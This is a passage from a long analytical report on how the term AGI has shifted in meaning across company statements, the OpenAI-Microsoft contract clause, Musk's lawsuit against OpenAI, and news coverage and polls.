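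Altman gave a new definition in *Three Observations* in February 2025. He called AGI "a weakly defined term" but said OpenAI generally meant "a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many fields". The Charter had required highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The new definition is easier to meet because it requires only human-level performance, covers many fields rather than most economically valuable work, and omits autonomy. This is semantic drift in the strict sense, since one company lowered its standard for the same term.

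Altman's main example of what was coming was also far from a highly autonomous system. He described a software agent that could do most of what an engineer with a few years' experience does, on tasks of up to a couple of days. It would need a lot of supervision, would not have the biggest new ideas, and would be surprisingly bad at some things. Altman did not say that this agent would be AGI, but he used it to explain how the technology would change work.

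In a footnote to *Three Observations*, Altman wrote that he was using the term AGI to communicate clearly and did not intend to alter or interpret the definitions in OpenAI's relationship with Microsoft, its largest partner, whose contract then gave the arrival of AGI commercial consequences. OpenAI could therefore use the term differently in public than it did with Microsoft.

Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* (2025) describes a different sequence for the field as a whole. It says developers first wanted a machine that could do any human task, including physical ones such as fixing a car, then narrowed the goal to tasks at a computer, and then to economically valuable tasks at a computer. Many developers dropped physical work, but OpenAI doesn't fit the sequence because it started with economically valuable work in 2018.

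### Had AGI arrived?

OpenAI's leaders did not move steadily from calling AGI distant to calling it present. In June 2025 Altman wrote on his blog that ChatGPT was, "in some big sense", already more powerful than people and that humanity was close to building superintelligence (The Washington Times, 2025). Two months later OpenAI released GPT-5, which many people found disappointing. When CNBC asked Altman about AGI and the new model, he replied, "I think it's not a super useful term" (Newsio, *Sam Altman now says AGI, or human-level AI, is ‘not a super useful term’*, 2025).

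By autumn, Sam Altman was treating labels such as AGI and superintelligence as nearly interchangeable. When asked to explain OpenAI's many deals in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*, he said the company was trying to build "very capable AI, AGI, superintelligence".

Altman went furthest in December 2025. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"* quotes him proposing that everyone agree AGI "kinda went whooshing by" and adding "okay, fine, we built AGIs". He thought the mistake had been that "we never defined that". If "we" meant OpenAI, this was wrong, since the company had published three definitions by then. To avoid the same mistake with superintelligence, he suggested defining it as a system that does a better job than any person, even one using AI, as US president, head of a major company or leader of a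 very large laboratory. This standard is much more demanding than any of OpenAI's definitions of AGI, and it would be hard to test without putting an AI system in one of those jobs.

OpenAI then went back to describing AGI as still to come. In spring 2026, Brockman told Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that text models were "going to go to AGI". In July, Altman judged that AGI was very close and that GPT-5.6 was near the threshold, according to Long's *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, a Chinese report on another podcast. If OpenAI had already built AGIs by December, a newer model should have been past the threshold. Also that July, Fortune (2026) reported that Altman was thinking about what would come after superintelligence for the first time in over a decade.

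Spoken remarks are looser than published definitions, and Altman made his December comment partly to end a tiresome argument. He also said that people disagreed about whether AGI had been built. Even so, he used the term in both interviews as though listeners would know where the threshold was.

The sharpest contrast came in September 2026. Information Age quotes Altman as calling AGI "very poorly defined" on the first episode of the Sources podcast, which Sources' *Trailer* had announced for 1 September. It is less certain that he called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" in the same interview, because Wu (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* ("What would it take for AGI to have really arrived?"), reports that he only came close to doing so. Two days later Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era.

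When a reporter asked Brockman whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, he said the term no longer triggered anything in a contract. He called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report that Siegler quotes. Altman and Brockman could both be right, because a term can still be useful for marking an occasion when people don't agree on its definition.

### "Powerful AI" and "minimal AGI"

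Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought the term AGI was too vague. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay about the benefits AI could bring, he used "powerful AI" instead and listed what he meant by it. In Wu's summary of the list, the system would match or exceed top experts in most important fields and work independently on tasks that take hours, days or weeks. It could also run as millions of copies, each working much faster than a person.

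Amodei's description sets a higher bar than Altman's "human level, in many fields", and he placed such a system in the future. The properties he listed are easier to debate than the word AGI. People can ask how long a system works without help, or how many copies a data centre can run, though "most important fields" is still open to interpretation. Despite Anthropic's change of term, executives there and at DeepMind still called themselves "AGI-pilled", Goldman (2025) noted in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift*. Some take this slang to mean believing AGI is imminent, and others take it to mean only that models will keep improving.

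Google DeepMind went on using AGI and tried to measure it in more detail than its 2023 grid had. In March 2026, as Wu recounts, the company divided general intelligence into ten abilities:

- perception, attention, memory and learning
- reasoning, problem-solving and the generation of outputs such as text
- metacognition (awareness of one's own thinking), executive functions such as planning, and social cognition

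DeepMind proposed testing each ability with unpublished questions and comparing models with a representative sample of people, to show where each model fell in the human range. With Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions, it offered $200,000 for tests of the five abilities that existing benchmarks covered worst. A profile of these results can show that a model reasons better than most people but learns worse, though it doesn't establish which profile would count as AGI.

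DeepMind's co-founders also set different bars. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive, uses AGI to mean a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has suggested testing for it by training a system only on what was known in 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Very few humans could pass that test. In Google DeepMind's podcast in December 2025, Shane Legg set a lower bar with "minimal AGI", a system that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Such a system might be unable to derive general relativity. Legg used the word "minimal" to indicate the lower standard, but OpenAI gave no such indication when it lowered its own.

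### The turn to superintelligence

Goldman recalls that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had previously said the company was committed to "building full general intelligence" for its products and services. In mid-2025 he put Meta's AI work into a division called Meta Superintelligence Labs and promised "personal superintelligence", AI that would help each user pursue their own goals. "Superintelligence" sounds like a higher target than "general intelligence", but the promise was mainly about what the technology would be for and who would have it.

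Microsoft also adopted the word "superintelligence". Windows Central reports that a new agreement with OpenAI left Microsoft free to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, said that the superintelligence Microsoft was pursuing should serve humans and that the company would abandon the work if it threatened humanity. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, meanwhile played down the race to AGI and stressed practical results.

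"Superintelligence" also began to be used more loosely. Daniel Saks, who runs the AI company Landbase, told Goldman that the future lay in models with superhuman performance in particular fields, which Goldman describes as a shift towards "domain-specific 'superintelligences'". By that standard, the chess computer Deep Blue was already a superintelligence. The phrase keeps the high level of skill but drops the generality, which early AGI researchers had wanted to bring back.

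### Two essays and four rhetorical moves

Some researchers focus less on the definition than on what company leaders gain by describing the future. In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) compared *Machines of Loving Grace* with Altman's *The Intelligence Age*, which was published a few weeks earlier and was about a tenth as long. In it, Altman predicted that superintelligence might come in "a few thousand days" (Chris Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’ away*). Barkett examined each author's word choices and omissions and identified four moves that the essays share.

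In the first move, the author rejects the role of prophet and then takes it up. Amodei criticises AI leaders who talk as if they were leading their people to salvation, then predicts a doubled human lifespan and the end of most cancers. The second move presents AI as the next stage of history. Altman takes the reader from the Stone Age through farming and industry to the Intelligence Age, and sums up decades of research and investment as "deep learning worked". Barkett points out that this account hides the choices particular people and companies made.

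The third move is to admit a risk, then quickly make it part of an optimistic story. Altman mentions job losses, then says that nobody today wishes they were a lamplighter. The fourth is to make companies like the author's own seem indispensable without discussing their commercial interests. Neither essay mentions competitors, revenue or obligations to investors. Amodei names Anthropic only twice, but the future he describes seems to require a company very like it.

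Barkett argues that the shared pattern comes at least partly from the two companies' position. They build a technology that few outsiders understand, with little regulation and enormous sums of money at stake, so their leaders are drawn towards presenting themselves as its natural stewards. On this account, the essays help create the authority that Altman and Amodei appear to speak with.

Barkett's reading is more persuasive on Amodei than on Altman. The first move is to reject the role of prophet, but the sentence Barkett cites as Altman's example only concedes that the story will not be entirely positive, which is the third move. Two essays are also too few to distinguish a company's position from the conventions of this kind of essay, or from one leader copying another. Barkett acknowledges that imitation and shared market pressures may be part of the explanation, and that no closely comparable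 company is available as a contrast.

Barkett also says that close reading cannot show how readers responded, and the study contains no evidence that the essays persuaded anyone or gave either company more authority. The study suggests that the choice of word may matter less than it seems. Although Amodei avoided "AGI" because of its associations, Barkett still found the same promises and much the same treatment of risk.

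### Why the language changed

Barkett considers a simpler explanation, that talk of inevitable progress supports a company's valuation and talk of helping humanity keeps regulators friendly. Barkett partly accepts this but argues that it takes the companies' interests as given, whereas the essays help define the role that comes with those interests. That may be true, but it is hard to test. Two essays from one autumn also can't explain why Altman used the term differently in 2023, 2025 and 2026. The companies' position at the frontier of AI changed much less over those years than their language did.

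Commercial motives explain some of the timing. Goldman writes that the term AGI had helped OpenAI raise billions, and that the retreat from it in August 2025 followed GPT-5's weak reception and wider fears that progress was slowing. Brockman brought the term back to launch a much stronger model. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia announced a plan in September 2025 to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, is another example. According to Wu, Huang said in 2024 that AGI might arrive within five years if it meant passing nearly every human exam. In March 2026 he said he thought AGI had been achieved. Six months later he announced that it had arrived with Astra, and credited Nvidia's computing systems.

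However, a pure sales strategy would have been more consistent. Altman called the term sloppy in the same month that he said OpenAI knew how to build AGI. He disparaged it again two days before the Astra launch, which was unlikely to help prepare the market for his colleague's announcement.

The evidence for recruitment as a motive is weaker. Goldman reports that OpenAI's head of sales called her team "AGI Sherpas" and that Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, led researchers in chants of "Feel the AGI!" These stories show that the goal helped unite the staff, but not that people joined because of the word or that OpenAI changed its definition to attract them. Wu's claim that an AGI story helps companies compete for talent, among other things, is plausible, but Wu offers no hiring data.

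Altman and others may also have changed their minds as the systems improved. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says ChatGPT would have passed for an AGI* quotes Altman saying that many people ten years earlier would have accepted a system like GPT-4 as AGI, but now they see "a nice little chatbot". The same shift in standards had happened with chess, and The Decoder calls it the "AI effect". Models also improved so unevenly that a single threshold became less informative, which is a good reason to prefer levels or to call AGI weakly defined. But uneven progress does not explain how OpenAI could have built AGIs in December and be approaching AGI the following July.

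Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told Goldman that Altman was calling the term useless to avoid regulation. Tegmark compared this to a cocaine salesman saying it's unclear whether cocaine is really a drug. Vagueness could help a company avoid rules about AGI. But Altman was also telling the public that OpenAI was pursuing superintelligence, a term unlikely to reassure regulators.

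OpenAI's leaders mentioned only one influence on their use of the term, the company's contract with Microsoft. Altman added a footnote about it when he defined AGI in 2025, and Brockman brought it up in 2026 when explaining what the word meant. Goldman also cites a Wired report that people inside OpenAI debated whether publishing a paper on measuring AI progress might make it harder for the company to declare that it had achieved AGI.

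## What happened when AGI was written into contracts and lawsuits?

Between 2019 and 2026, OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft included an "AGI clause", under which Microsoft would lose some of its rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI had built AGI. The companies rewrote the clause twice and then dropped it, and OpenAI apparently never invoked it. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, also asked a court to rule that GPT-4 was AGI, but the court never did.

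| Terms | Who could declare AGI | Test | Effect of a declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's board | The Charter's definition | Microsoft would have no licence to the AGI |
| 2023, according to press reports | OpenAI's board, using a method Microsoft approved | Ability to generate about $100 billion in profits | Microsoft's exclusive rights would end |
| October 2025, unchanged in February 2026 | OpenAI, if an expert panel agreed | Undisclosed | Exclusive rights and revenue sharing would end, but Microsoft could use the models until 2032 |
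| April 2026 | Nobody | None | None |

### The 2019 licence

OpenAI (2019) announced in July that Microsoft was investing $1 billion in the company. To cover its costs, OpenAI would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as the preferred partner for selling them. Brockman said OpenAI could choose whether to license any given technology, Fortune (2019) reported.

This arrangement let OpenAI take Microsoft's money without promising it AGI, the technology OpenAI cared about most. Microsoft got products to sell, but OpenAI's nonprofit board could one day declare that OpenAI had achieved AGI and deny Microsoft access to it. According to The Information, a technology news site, Microsoft's executives had few reservations about this because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy.

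The contract became public only in May 2026, as a trial exhibit. The Verge's *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* reports that the 36-page agreement used the Charter's definition, a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Unlike the Charter, the contract specified who would judge whether a system met that definition, but it did not make the definition more precise.

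OpenAI's 2019 public announcement already described AGI differently from its contract. It referred to a system that could master a field to the level of a world expert, and more fields than any one person. A machine that was a superb physicist, chemist and composer might fit that description while doing little of the work people are paid for.

### The $100 billion test

When Microsoft invested another $10 billion in OpenAI in 2023, the companies added a financial test called "Sufficient AGI" to their contract. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*, which summarises reporting by The Information, Microsoft's exclusive rights would end if OpenAI's board determined that its AI could generate the maximum profits OpenAI's investors were entitled to. The AI did not need to have earned the money yet, but Microsoft had to approve the method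 for deciding whether it could.

The figure came from limits on how much profit each investor could take. Ithildin's *Musk v Altman*, a dossier on the lawsuit that cites a court order, lists targets for Microsoft of $20 billion on its 2019 investment, $12 billion on one from 2021 and $60 billion on the one from 2023. These add up to $92 billion, and the total for all the early investors was about $100 billion. The $60 billion target was due to grow by 20% a year from January 2025, so the threshold for AGI would have risen by $12 billion in the first year even if the technology had not changed.

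This makes more sense as a guarantee for an investor than as a definition of intelligence. Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights until OpenAI had something valuable enough to repay it in full. The separate name, "Sufficient AGI", suggests the companies knew they were not simply restating the Charter.

Reports disagree about how the profit test fitted with the Charter's definition. Willison (2026), *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes The Information as saying that OpenAI would achieve AGI "only when" its systems could generate the profits, which leaves open whether the profits alone would be enough. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, the systems had to generate the profits and also outperform humans at most commercially valuable work. At the time, OpenAI did not expect to make its first annual profit until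 2029.

### Two systems judged by two tests

Suppose OpenAI builds a system that does most paid work better than people, without supervision. Rivals sell equally good systems, which pushes the price down to roughly the cost of running the system, so OpenAI can expect to make only $1 billion from it in total. OpenAI also has a chatbot that makes frequent mistakes and needs a person to check its work, but so many people subscribe that it can earn $150 billion.

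| System | By the Charter | By the profit test alone | By both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outperforms people, earns little | AGI | Not AGI | Not AGI |
| Needs supervision, earns a lot | Not AGI | AGI | Not AGI |

Each system would count as AGI under either the Charter or the profit test, but not both. If the contract required both conditions, neither system would count and Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights.

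The profit test is also less exact than its dollar figure suggests. It concerns what the AI is able to earn, so a system that OpenAI gave away could still pass if customers would have paid enough for it. Somebody would have to estimate profits at prices OpenAI wasn't charging. The reported wording sets no time limit either, so a product that could earn $5 billion a year might pass if the forecast ran for twenty years. Microsoft's right to approve the method was therefore important, since the choice of method could decide the result.

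### The expert panel

By 2025, OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval to restructure its for-profit arm. Microsoft withheld it, partly because it wanted the AGI clause removed. According to The Decoder, Altman suggested that AGI was within sight, while Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, dismissed this as "AGI hype" and said the real test would be world GDP growing by 10% a year. Each man favoured the standard that suited his company, because a low threshold would release OpenAI from its obligations sooner and a high one would protect Microsoft's rights for longer.

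The negotiators also discussed replacing AGI in the clause with artificial superintelligence, a grander term that had commercial appeal because it would have pushed the threshold further into the future. Microsoft had another reason to care about the definition, since its contract reportedly barred it from developing its own AGI until 2030. The Reuters commentary *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* predicted that an opaque agreement with so much money at stake would almost inevitably lead to a contractual dispute.

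OpenAI and Microsoft renegotiated their agreement. OpenAI (2025) announced on 28 October that it would still declare AGI, but that an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. The announcement did not specify who the experts would be, how the companies would choose them, or what test they would apply.

Microsoft now had much less to lose from a declaration of AGI. TechRadar's *Microsoft says ‘once AGI is declared by OpenAI’ it will be verified* stressed that Microsoft would keep access to OpenAI's models after AGI arrived. Its rights to models and products ran until 2032. A verified declaration would end Microsoft's exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue, which The Decoder had put at 20%. Microsoft would also lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, but those rights were due to expire in 2030 anyway. OpenAI still had a financial reason to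 declare AGI early, and the verification panel protected Microsoft against that.

In one part of the deal, the companies used a number instead of a judgement about AGI. Microsoft could now pursue AGI itself, but if it used OpenAI's technology to do so before OpenAI had declared AGI, its models would be subject to thresholds based on the amount of computing used to train them. The companies could measure that amount during training, whereas they would have had to argue about whether a model was going to be AGI.

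### The end of the clause

In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft published a joint statement the same day OpenAI announced new funding and partners, to make clear that the new deals, including one with Amazon, did not alter their existing agreement (OpenAI, 2026). The companies confirmed that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged, but they did not repeat the definition.

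It also confirmed that OpenAI was still sharing revenue with Microsoft. Altman had said on a podcast two months earlier that "we built AGIs", but that had no effect on the contract. The revenue sharing would have ended if OpenAI had formally declared that it had achieved AGI and the panel had verified the claim.

Two months later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The percentage stayed the same, but the total was now capped. Microsoft kept its licence until 2032 but lost exclusivity, and OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft also stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue.

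The April announcement never mentions AGI. Willison and Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, both took its phrase about technology progress to mean that the clause no longer applied. In September, Brockman said that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, which supports their reading.

Under the new terms, OpenAI could no longer end its payments early by declaring AGI, and Microsoft was no longer guaranteed exclusive rights until AGI arrived. Microsoft's exclusive rights had probably already lost some of their value. Foley points out that OpenAI already had deals with Amazon and Google, and quotes an analyst, Wes Miller, who thought the new terms were partly an acknowledgment that neither company was clearly in the lead any more.

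### Musk's claim that GPT-4 was AGI

In a *Complaint* filed in San Francisco on 29 February, Musk (2024) accused OpenAI of breaking a "Founding Agreement" to develop AGI as a nonprofit for the benefit of humanity. He alleged that "GPT-4 is an AGI algorithm" and that Microsoft's licence therefore did not cover it. He asked the court to rule that both GPT-4 and Q*, a secretive OpenAI project that Reuters had reported on, were AGI, though he conceded that it was not clear what Q* was.

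The complaint cited GPT-4's exam results as evidence that it was AGI. GPT-4 had scored in the 90th percentile on the bar exam and the 99th on the verbal part of a graduate admissions test, and had scored 77% on an advanced sommelier exam. The complaint also quoted Microsoft's own "Sparks" paper, which called GPT-4 an early but still incomplete version of an AGI system.

This falls well short of the Charter's definition, which the complaint quoted. Exam results don't show that a system is highly autonomous. The complaint claimed only that GPT-4 was better than humans at "a wide variety of economically valuable tasks", but the definition requires outperforming them at *most* economically valuable work. GPT-4 better fit the complaint's own looser account of AGI, a machine that, like a human, has intelligence for a wide variety of tasks.

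The complaint made a stronger point about who would decide whether OpenAI had reached AGI. OpenAI's board had dismissed Altman in November 2023, and most of its members left when he returned days later. Musk argued that the new board was too close to Microsoft, had "every reason to delay" finding that OpenAI had reached AGI, and would put it off indefinitely. The 2025 dispute suggests that Musk was wrong about which way the board would be biased, since OpenAI fought to keep the clause and stood to gain from declaring AGI early. But he was right to worry about leaving the decision to a board with so much at stake.

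Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI called the lawsuit "frivolous" and "incoherent". In a later court filing, OpenAI (2025) described AGI as artificial intelligence "with the ability to outperform humans". This description omits autonomy and economically valuable work, which are both in the wording of OpenAI's contract.

Musk filed a new lawsuit in federal court later in 2024. The complaint, which HackerNoon reposted, still alleged that OpenAI had "reached the threshold of AGI", citing GPT-4. The alleged breaches included keeping research secret and licensing GPT-4 exclusively to Microsoft, as another HackerNoon extract shows. A court could decide whether OpenAI had done those things, and whether it had promised not to, without deciding whether GPT-4 was AGI.

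### Why the verdict left the question open

In January 2026 a federal judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, sent Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft to trial. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026) describes the dispute as being over whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding mission as a public charity. In April Musk acknowledged under questioning that no contract had set the terms of his donation, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Says No Contract Dictating His Early Donation to OpenAI* (2026). He said he had relied on his understanding of the mission and on OpenAI's corporate charter.

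AGI came up constantly at the trial because it is part of OpenAI's mission, but The Information observed that it "eluded direct discussion". Gonzalez Rogers told the jury that this was not a technical case. She barred both sides from discussing the risks of AGI in detail, because the issue was whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust, a duty to use donated money for a charitable purpose.

A list of trial exhibits on Hugging Face includes a March 2026 post in which Musk wrote that Tesla would be "one of the companies to make AGI". On the stand, he said that Tesla was not currently working on AGI, according to Lopatto, who covered the trial for The Verge. The two statements are compatible because the post was about the future, but investors who read it would probably not have expected his testimony.

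On 18 May the nine jurors took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that their verdict was only advisory, but that Judge Gonzalez Rogers adopted it as the court's own. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) explains that Musk had missed a three-year limit. The court dismissed his claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment as untimely, along with his claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI.

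Musk lost his lawsuit against OpenAI because he filed too late, so the court did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. The law scholars Murray and Andhov (2026) stress this point in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, and they expect any appeal to be limited to the question of timing. Even if the court had ruled on the mission, it probably would not have needed to say whether GPT-4 was AGI, because OpenAI could have broken a promise to remain a charity either way.

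### Could anyone have enforced it?

The clause might have been enforceable even though AGI is a vague term. Courts regularly interpret terms such as "reasonable" and "material", and a judge could have heard experts on what counts as "most economically valuable work". But no court had to interpret the clause, so it is unclear how well the definition would have held up. Both companies had excellent lawyers and billions of dollars at stake, and their preference for avoiding a ruling seems to suggest that they were unsure too.

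Even without being enforced, the clause gave OpenAI bargaining power because OpenAI might declare that it had reached AGI. Microsoft negotiated for years to limit the damage a declaration could do. The definition of AGI could be unclear as long as a declaration was plausible enough that Microsoft couldn't ignore the possibility. A declaration became more plausible as OpenAI's models improved.

The contracts and the trial are not good evidence of what the public means by AGI. The 2019 contract stayed private for almost seven years, and its purpose was to divide rights and money, not to describe ordinary usage. Press reports of the $100 billion test may have led some readers to think of AGI as a profit target, but neither the contracts nor the trial show how many. OpenAI's leaders distinguished the contractual meaning from the ordinary one, as Altman did in his February 2025 footnote.

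## How have journalists used AGI, and what does the public take it to mean?

No published study appears to have systematically recorded what journalists mean by AGI. Individual articles define it quite differently, often without citing a source. The most direct evidence about the public is a 2023 survey of American adults, whose median forecasts were two years until AGI and five until human-level AI. Respondents may have thought of AGI as the lesser achievement, but the survey defined neither term, and many could have been guessing.

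### Counting the word

Financial analysts publish counts of how many earnings calls, in which companies discuss their results with investors, mention "AI", not AGI. John Butters of the data company FactSet searches transcripts of these calls, and *Highest Number of S&P 500 Earnings Calls Citing “AI”* (Butters, 2025) reports that 287 cited "AI" between mid-June and early September 2025. The figure for the next quarter was 306, more than double the five-year average of 136, according to Fortune (2025). Executives were clearly talking about AI much more than before, but a call counts even if the only AI discussed is a customer-service chatbot.

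The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's *AI and Productivity* (2026) covers 490,000 transcripts. It measures how often executives mentioned AI and separates their claims about the present from those about the future. About 95% of the sentences that connected AI with productivity referred to future gains. Researchers could sort sentences about AGI the same way to find out when speakers began to describe it as something that already existed.

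Studies of news coverage are more relevant to the question but don't answer it. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) says as background that AGI "can take a range of meanings" but usually refers to AI that does a wide range of human tasks as well as humans do. The study did not sort articles by how they defined AGI, and it acknowledges that its dataset may lack articles that mention AGI but don't otherwise mention AI.

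In a much larger study, *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) used software that groups texts by topic to analyse millions of newspaper articles and Twitter posts about AI from 2018 to 2024. They also interviewed 57 AI professionals. They identified three main debates: how people make AI, whether an AI system is a tool or something like a mind, and whether to speed up or slow down its development. They also point out that "AI" has many meanings. On social media alone, it can refer to the algorithm that chooses which posts people see or to a fake user who writes them. They suggest that such broad use may make the word less informative. The same could be true of AGI, but they set out to map debates about AI in general, not to record what each writer meant by one term.

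*Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News* (2024) cites a study of British news that has "pseudo-artificial general intelligence" in its title. The phrase seems to be the researchers' label for what the coverage led readers to expect, so it isn't evidence that British reporters used the term AGI.

Even a perfect count of how often "AGI" appears would not show whether its meaning had changed. Suppose a newspaper used the term in 10 articles in 2021 and 500 in 2026, and in both years the term meant a machine that could do whatever a person can in nine out of ten of those articles. Usage would have grown fiftyfold with no change in meaning. If the newspaper instead published 100 such articles in each year, but the share in which the term meant superintelligence rose from 5% to 40%, the meaning would have changed a lot while the count stayed the same.

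A study that could detect drift would follow the same newspapers, magazines and news agencies from several years before ChatGPT to the present. It would search for both the abbreviation and the full phrase, and throw out articles where AGI stands for adjusted gross income, a figure on American tax returns. Two people would then read each article independently and record:

- whether it defines AGI, and whom it credits for the definition
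- how well a system must perform, and at what range of tasks
- whether it treats AGI as existing, imminent or distant
- whether the claim is the journalist's own or comes from someone the journalist quotes

The last item matters because a reporter who quotes Jensen Huang saying that AGI has arrived hasn't necessarily adopted his meaning. The study would also have to compare similar kinds of article. If business reporters took over a subject that science reporters used to cover, the typical meaning in a newspaper could change even if no individual reporter had changed theirs.

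### Five articles compared

Without such a study, the best option is to read dated articles closely. In April 2023, Jiang and Feng covered a statement by China's Politburo for the South China Morning Post in *China's leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks*. In September 2026, Information Age covered the claim that GPT-6 Astra had begun the AGI era. Ten days later, Scientific American published Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, an article about the term itself. The table compares these three articles with those by The Next Web and Science News on what developers were aiming for.

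| Date | Article | Meaning given to AGI | Whose definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | The Next Web | Machines smarter than people | OpenAI's, loosely paraphrased |
| April 2023 | Jiang and Feng | "A more powerful version of current AI technologies" | No source given |
| 2025 | Science News | A goal that shrank from any human task to paid work at a computer | AI developers' |
| 7 September 2026 | Information Age | AI "equally as intelligent as humans" | The usual one, with no source given |
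| 17 September 2026 | Musser | No single meaning | Several researchers' |

Jiang and Feng's description distinguishes AGI from ChatGPT only in degree. It doesn't compare AGI with people or mention the breadth of its abilities, and it sets no threshold, so almost any improved model would qualify. Readers could easily have taken AGI to mean the next generation of chatbots, especially as the rest of the report was about ChatGPT and its Chinese rivals. The term was admittedly awkward to explain, because the Chinese phrase can also mean general-purpose AI.

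Information Age's definition is closer to what the early researchers had in mind, but the article soon introduces three more. Two are OpenAI's, one from its Charter and one from 2023, although the article omits "highly" from the Charter's "highly autonomous systems". The third is from Toby Walsh, the sceptic from the University of New South Wales, who judges Astra by whether it has matched "all human cognitive capabilities". A system as intelligent as a person overall would satisfy the reporter's definition but fail Walsh's test if it lacked even one of those capabilities.

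The article covers the disagreement better than most because it includes Rebecca Johnson's criticisms of both of OpenAI's definitions. She concludes that there is no "sufficiently stable definition" for judging whether Astra is AGI. However, the article doesn't apply her questions to its own definition, "equally as intelligent as humans", which also doesn't specify which humans or at what tasks.

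The 2026 article sets a higher standard for AGI than the 2023 article, but this is poor evidence that the term's meaning drifted. The two articles come from different outlets in different countries, and one explained a political statement while the other checked a company's claim. The Next Web had also used a stricter standard than either, five years before Jiang and Feng. Most of the articles take their definition from developers or give one without a source.

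### Has the meaning slipped?

Musser's article is the most direct journalistic account of the change. Musser describes AGI as a term that united researchers on the margins of their field and that business leaders later took over. Ben Goertzel recalls that anyone who talked about building real thinking machines in those early days seemed like "a nutcase". Musser says the idea of generality has lately merged with that of superhuman intelligence.

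The main support for this comes from Blaise Agüera y Arcas, the Google vice president who argued in 2023 that AGI already existed. He told Musser that many people who say AGI now mean superintelligence, or else are asking whether a machine is conscious or has a soul. According to Goertzel, the early researchers fully expected AGI to lead to superintelligence, because they saw the human level as "an arbitrary point" that machines would pass, but they still thought of the two as different stages.

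Musser then asks whether today's systems qualify, and the researchers each use a different test. Agüera y Arcas thinks AGI arrived with language models. Predicting the next word well takes grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world, even though the task sounds narrow, and a model that has learned to do it can attempt an open-ended range of requests. He calls language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains much broader abilities. Musser points out that human language doesn't work this way, since people who lose it through brain damage may still be able to do mathematics or play chess. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models don't separate language from reasoning so cleanly.

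Joscha Bach, another of the early AGI researchers, objects that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet. He says it would be more compact than a person and would have read far less, yet would learn and reason better. This standard is much higher than human-level intelligence, because no human could meet it. Goertzel, who has used Astra, says it does only what he could do himself, but faster, and lacks a creative spark.

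"Slipped" is therefore slightly misleading, since it suggests that AGI once had a fixed meaning. Musser recognises that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions and is still in the future by others. The article also dates the field's use of the name AGI to the 1990s, although Goertzel's group only chose it in about 2002. These small points make the early use of the term look more settled than it was.

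The bigger weakness is that Musser relies on what a few researchers have noticed. Agüera y Arcas is well placed to hear how people in the industry talk, and his remark fits Sam Altman's habit of treating AGI and superintelligence as nearly interchangeable. But if AGI means superintelligence, his own 2023 claim was wrong, so he has a reason to see that usage as a confusion. A survey could test his impression of what "many people" mean.

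### What polls ask

Most of the prominent polls from autumn 2026 were about AI, not AGI. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report on a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 8% thought it was developing too slowly. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published four weeks after Astra's launch, found that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. These answers show that many people were worried, but people can worry about AI without knowing what AGI is.

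Pollsters can also ask about a specific ability. YouGov's *Do you think AI will be able to solve math problems* (2026) asked in November whether AI would solve problems that the best human mathematicians can't. People can answer that without knowing technical terms, and it is fairly clear what would prove them right or wrong. The answers are a better guide to what people expect of AI, but they don't show what people think AGI means.

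### Two years or five?

The Sentience Institute, a nonprofit research group, asked about AGI directly in a 2023 supplement to its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey series. *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) describes the supplement, which 1,099 American adults answered between May and July. The sample matched the US census on age, gender, region, ethnicity, education and income.

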